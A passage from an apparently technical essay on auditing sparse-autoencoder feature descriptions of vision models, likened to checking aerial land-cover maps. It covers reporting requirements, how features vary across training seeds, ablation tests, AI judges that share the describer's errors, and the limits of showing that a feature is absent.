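A reader should be able to recalculate the main figures and see which choices affected them. For that, the report needs to give:

1. **The catalogue:** the model version, layer, SAE run and probing dataset, and the system and instructions that produced the descriptions.
2. **The population:** how many features there are, how many never fire, how many have no description, and which of these the results cover.
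3. **The sample:** how the auditor defined the groups, how large each one is, how many features were drawn from it and by what random procedure.
4. **The rule for "right":** the activation cutoff, the pass mark and the date on which the auditor fixed them.
5. **The images:** how many each description was tested on, how the auditor chose and weighted them, whether any were synthetic, and whether the describer had seen any of them.
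6. **The judges:** who they were, what they could see, how often they disagreed, and whether they shared a model or tool with the describer.
7. **Any AI judge's errors:** the size of the human-checked sample, *q*₀ and *q*₁ for each group with intervals, and the results before and after correction.
8. **The results:** the share right in each group, with intervals, and then the catalogue figure with the weights behind it. False claims and omissions should appear separately.
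9. **The baseline:** how often the same judges accepted descriptions that belonged to other features, or descriptions of an untrained SAE's features.
10. **The exclusions:** every feature or image that the auditor dropped, and why.
11. **The raw data:** the sampled descriptions, images, activations and verdicts, so that someone else can apply a different rule or repeat the judging.

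## Where does the comparison with aerial photographs fail?

The audit in the last section treats a catalogue of feature descriptions much like a land-cover map. Marshes exist whether or not anyone maps them, and people had a word for them long before they had maps of them. A feature, however, exists only inside a model, and often only because somebody trained an SAE on that model. This difference causes problems, but it also allows tests that no photo interpreter could run.

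### No ground to visit

If two interpreters can't agree whether some plants are nipa palm or wild cane, someone can wade into the swamp and look. But researchers can check a description of a feature only against the feature's activations, and several descriptions may fit those equally well.

Suppose a feature is active on every snowplough in the probing dataset and on nothing else. All the snowploughs are orange and stand on snow, and no other image shows an orange vehicle or a vehicle on white ground. "Snowplough", "orange vehicle" and "vehicle on white ground" then get the same perfect score. A tester can separate them with new images, as in this invented example:

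| New image | "Snowplough" | "Orange vehicle" | "Vehicle on white ground" | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue snowplough on snow | Fits | Doesn't fit | Fits | 7.9 (active) |
| Orange snowplough in a dry depot | Fits | Fits | Doesn't fit | 0.2 (inactive) |
| Grey lorry on a salt flat | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit | Fits | 7.1 (active) |

Only "vehicle on white ground" fits all three results. It may still be wrong, since "large object on white ground" fits them too. A picture of a boulder on snow would distinguish the two. The tester can keep ruling out descriptions without ever proving that the remaining one is correct.

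This answers much of the objection, because photo interpreters have no equivalent. An interpreter who wonders whether the kiln or the quarry is the better sign of a cement works can only study the cement works that exist. Someone testing a feature description can request an image with a kiln and no quarry, or the reverse, and measure the feature's activation exactly. Field visits aren't a perfect authority either, because someone has to decide how many trees make a forest before a visit can settle whether an area is one.

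The tools for making new images are still imperfect. Gu and colleagues generated pictures from altered features and ran them back through the model. Features of single patches often had not changed as intended, but features that summarise a whole image moved in the right direction 87% of the time. Raising one of these whole-image features in three photographs of cars made the headlights taller and brighter.

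### Features without names

Colwell's key sorted plants that botanists had already named, but a vision model's feature may not correspond to anything people have a word for. Chiaburu and colleagues point out that researchers mostly assume it does.

How an SAE divides things into features also depends on its design. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary SAE with their own method, which computes the activations for each input in repeated steps instead of one. On the vision model CLIP, the ordinary SAE had one feature for beer-related objects, while the new method had five similar features for things such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. Neither division is wrong. The makers of Heath's keys could choose between "conifers" and separate entries for spruce, pine and larch according to what suited their users, but someone describing an SAE's features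 has to work with the divisions the SAE produced.

Some human concepts have no SAE feature that matches them well. Klotz and colleagues trained simple classifiers directly on CLIP's internal states to recognise the attributes of birds. These classifiers did much better than the best-matching SAE features, even in combinations of up to three features, so the SAEs had captured only part of what CLIP represents about birds.

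A description can still work when the feature has no ready-made name. Two strangers could apply "vehicle on white ground" to new images and mostly agree, even though nobody uses it as a category. If no phrase would produce that much agreement, the catalogue can leave the feature undescribed, much as Bigelow put light assembly plants under "miscellaneous".

### Features that change from run to run

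A second SAE trained on the same model may not learn the same features, whereas a second surveyor who maps the same county should find the same marshes. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on part of the language model Llama 3 8B. They changed only the seed, which sets the random values that training starts from, and 30% of the features appeared in both SAEs.

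For the vision model DINOv2, *Archetypal SAE* (2025) reports an average similarity of about 0.5 between SAEs trained with different random seeds, where 1 means identical directions. In the paper's rough interpretation, half the features reappear in a new run and half are new, but the average could also be about 0.5 if every feature changed somewhat.

That paper also proposed a more stable kind of SAE. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) attributed its stability to the experiments' design, because all the runs had started from identical directions and so agreed before any training. When they gave the runs different random starts in a test on a language model, runs of the new kind of SAE ended up about twice as far apart as runs of ordinary ones.

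The same doubt applies to a more reassuring result in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*. Retraining SAEs for PaliGemma 2 with a new seed gave an average similarity of 0.93, and over 99.5% of features had the same number as their closest match in the other run. The numbering is arbitrary, so both runs had probably started from the same SAE. The features survived retraining, but training from scratch might not have found them.

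Retraining the vision model itself can change its concepts too. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) compares two copies of a model fine-tuned on bird photographs with different random seeds. Individual concepts differed between the copies, but the copies were still more alike (0.89) than two models with different original training (0.80).

Instability would matter less if the features that disappear were unimportant, and there is decent evidence that many are. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the language model GPT-2 and counted how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the others. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of them. The researchers then removed either features that almost always reappeared or features that almost never did. Removing the unstable features harmed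 the model's predictions much less, even though the researchers removed four times as many of them to allow for their lower activity.

Together, the unstable features also spanned much the same space in every run. Similarly, two surveyors can describe positions in the same field using different axes, one using north and east and the other north-east and north-west.

*Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) reports that in the vision-language model SigLIP2, the instability was again mostly in features with little overall activation. This is only partly reassuring, because an overseer may care most about something that rarely appears in the model's inputs, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that rare or context-specific features are the ones that tend to vary.

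Even when two runs produce similar features, removing them may change the model's output in different ways. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, matched features from SAEs with different seeds, removed each one separately from a vision model and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the two changes differed by no more than half the size of the first. In a middle layer of DINOv2, 12% of pairs passed, compared with 41% in a late layer of SigLIP and 70% in a late layer of DINOv2 with a smaller SAE. No pair passed when the second SAE had random directions.

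The usual scores for descriptions may not reflect any of this. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on language models while holding some of the SAEs' parts at or near random values. Automatic explanations of these SAEs' features scored 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. A description can therefore be accurate about a feature that is largely an accident of training. A catalogue could mark which features reappear when an SAE is retrained from different starting points, which would take more computing but no extra human judging.

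### What a feature does to the output

An interpreter can identify an object correctly and still be wrong about what it means, as American analysts were about the tanker trucks in Iraq. An accurate description of what activates a feature can similarly mislead a reader who assumes that the feature affects the model's output.

Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, asked two vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5, whether a construction worker was close enough to an excavator to be struck by it. Zhou used 355 pairs of edited photographs, with the same worker pasted near the excavator in one and far from it in the other, and also trained a simple classifier on each model's internal state to read the worker's position. Given one near image and one far image, the classifier trained on Qwen scored the near one higher 82% of the time, but Qwen's own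 answers did so 68% of the time. For InternVL, the figures were 91% and 63%.

Both models therefore contained a fairly good estimate of the worker's position but used it poorly. Someone could find that estimate and correctly describe what it responds to, but would be wrong to expect the model to output "safe" whenever the worker was far away.

Photo interpreters have no equivalent of removing a feature and watching the output, because they can't remove a railway to see whether the factory still works. Removing features from PaliGemma 2 showed how those features affect the model's output, which no number of top images could show.

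These experiments can also mislead. Korznikov and colleagues found that their partly random SAEs were as good as fully trained ones at making targeted changes to a language model's answers (0.73 against 0.72). A successful change shows that a direction influences the output, but not that the SAE has found a unit the model uses.

A small effect is also hard to interpret, because removing a few parts of a model may change very little if many parts contribute to the behaviour. Zhou switched off the eight attention heads in Qwen whose attention to the image differed most between near and far scenes. This narrowed the gap between the scores for near and far images by only about 11% and didn't reduce the scores behind the false alarms.

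Researchers also need to measure a feature's effect on the model's output, not just its effect in the layer where it is found. By Li's standard, one pair of features contributed nearly the same thing to their layer, but removing each one changed the output quite differently. This difference persisted on a new set of images.

### When describer and judge make the same mistake

Unlike a field worker who visits a swamp, an AI judge may misread images in the same way as the describer.

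The models that Zhou tested shared such a mistake: they often answered "hazard" when the worker was far from the excavator. Qwen did so for 74% of these images, and InternVL did so for all of them. Distance made little difference to Qwen, which still gave a false alarm for 66% of the quarter of these images with the worker farthest away. The main cause was that a worker and an excavator appeared together. When Zhou removed the worker from the same scenes, Qwen answered "hazard" for only 11% of them.

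The two models' agreement on "hazard" was weak evidence that the answer was right, although an auditor might take it as confirmation because the models belong to different families. They agreed on "hazard" for 563 of the 710 images and were right about 300 of those, or 53%. Always answering "hazard" would have been right 50% of the time.

Zhou was studying hazard warnings, but a judge of feature descriptions could face nearly the same question. Suppose a feature is active on 100 images that show a worker and an excavator, and the worker is within reach of the machine in only 30 of them. The describer calls the feature "worker within reach of an excavator". An AI judge with Qwen's error rates on these images, and no other errors, would accept that description for about 77 of the 100.

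| Judge | Active images judged to fit | User's accuracy | Producer's accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI with Qwen's error rates | 77 | 100% | 77% | 0.87 |
| Careful person | 30 | 100% | 30% | 0.46 |

The description is far too narrow, but the AI judge's mistakes hide most of the omissions.

An auditor can look for such mistakes before relying on a judge. Zhou knew the right answer for each edited image because of how it was made, and an auditor could build similar pairs for other things that often appear together. This catches only the mistakes the auditor thinks to test for, so people still need to judge a random sample. If the describer's honesty is in doubt, people or systems that it can't influence need to check its descriptions.

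### What an overseer may conclude

A well-checked description supports only the prediction that, on images like those in the test, this feature of this SAE will usually be active when the image fits the description and inactive when it doesn't.

| Conclusion | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The feature responds in the same way to drawings or medical scans | A new test on those images |
| The feature is more than an accident of one training run | A matching feature in SAEs with different random starts |
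| The feature affects the model's decisions | An experiment that changes the feature and measures those decisions |
| The model relies on something irrelevant | Images with and without the irrelevant thing |
| The model has no feature of a certain kind | More than any catalogue can provide |

Even a modest prediction can point to a problem. Suppose a classifier of skin lesions relies on a feature described as "ruler". If doctors had placed rulers only beside the lesions that worried them, the classifier might have learned to classify lesions by the ruler. Someone who read the description could suspect this and test it by removing the rulers from some photographs.

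Well-documented cases of this kind are hard to find. Choi and colleagues list audits for hidden bias among the uses of SAEs, but the nearest good example from 2026 is Zhou's study of false alarms, which didn't involve feature descriptions. Zhou used edited photographs to expose the false alarms and unedited ones to confirm them. In 140 ordinary photographs, each showing a worker and an excavator, Qwen flagged 65 of the 70 real violations but cleared only 8 of the 70 safe scenes.

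Zhou also made Qwen's decision depend on its internal estimate of the worker's position. Qwen then cleared 58% of the far images, up from 36%, and caught the same share of hazards as before. This supports the diagnosis that Qwen had the information but wasn't using it. However, the change isn't ready to use as a fix, because the estimate was little better than guessing on the unedited photographs.

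A catalogue of features would probably not have revealed the flaw. Zhou trained SAEs on Qwen and, for each property, looked for the single feature that best separated images that had it from images that didn't. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best features scored 0.86 for workers and 0.83 for excavators, but only 0.55 for whether the worker was near or far. An overseer would have found accurate, harmless-looking entries for "worker" and "excavator" but nothing useful about distance.

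### Why a catalogue can't show that a harmful feature is absent

An aerial survey can sometimes support a claim of absence. If the photographs cover a whole county and interpreters find no airfields, the county probably has none, because airfields are too big to miss. A catalogue of a vision model's features can't support the same inference, because nobody knows how much of the model it covers.

Korznikov and colleagues tested coverage with artificial data built from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Four types of SAE each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were the most frequent ones.

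Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain harmful feature, and then searches a perfectly accurate catalogue and doesn't find it. If the SAE had a 43% chance of capturing the feature, the overseer's estimate should fall to 6%:

0.1 × 0.57 / (0.1 × 0.57 + 0.9) = 0.06

If the chance was 9%, the estimate should fall only to 9.2%. For a rare feature it would hardly change at all.

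Better methods may improve on this. Choi and colleagues' method recovered nearly all the known features in their own artificial tests. On CLIP, about 9,000 of the method's 12,288 features were consistent between runs, compared with about 4,000 for an ordinary SAE. This is good progress, but a method can be consistent between runs and still miss features.

SAEs also leave part of a model's internal state unexplained. Li's left roughly 5% to 10% of the variation unexplained, and Zhou's left 16% to 20%. A catalogue doesn't describe that remainder.

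Even a feature that is in the SAE can go undescribed. If a feature responds to a particular sticker on a road sign, and no image in the probing dataset shows it, the feature will seem never to fire and the describer will have nothing to describe.
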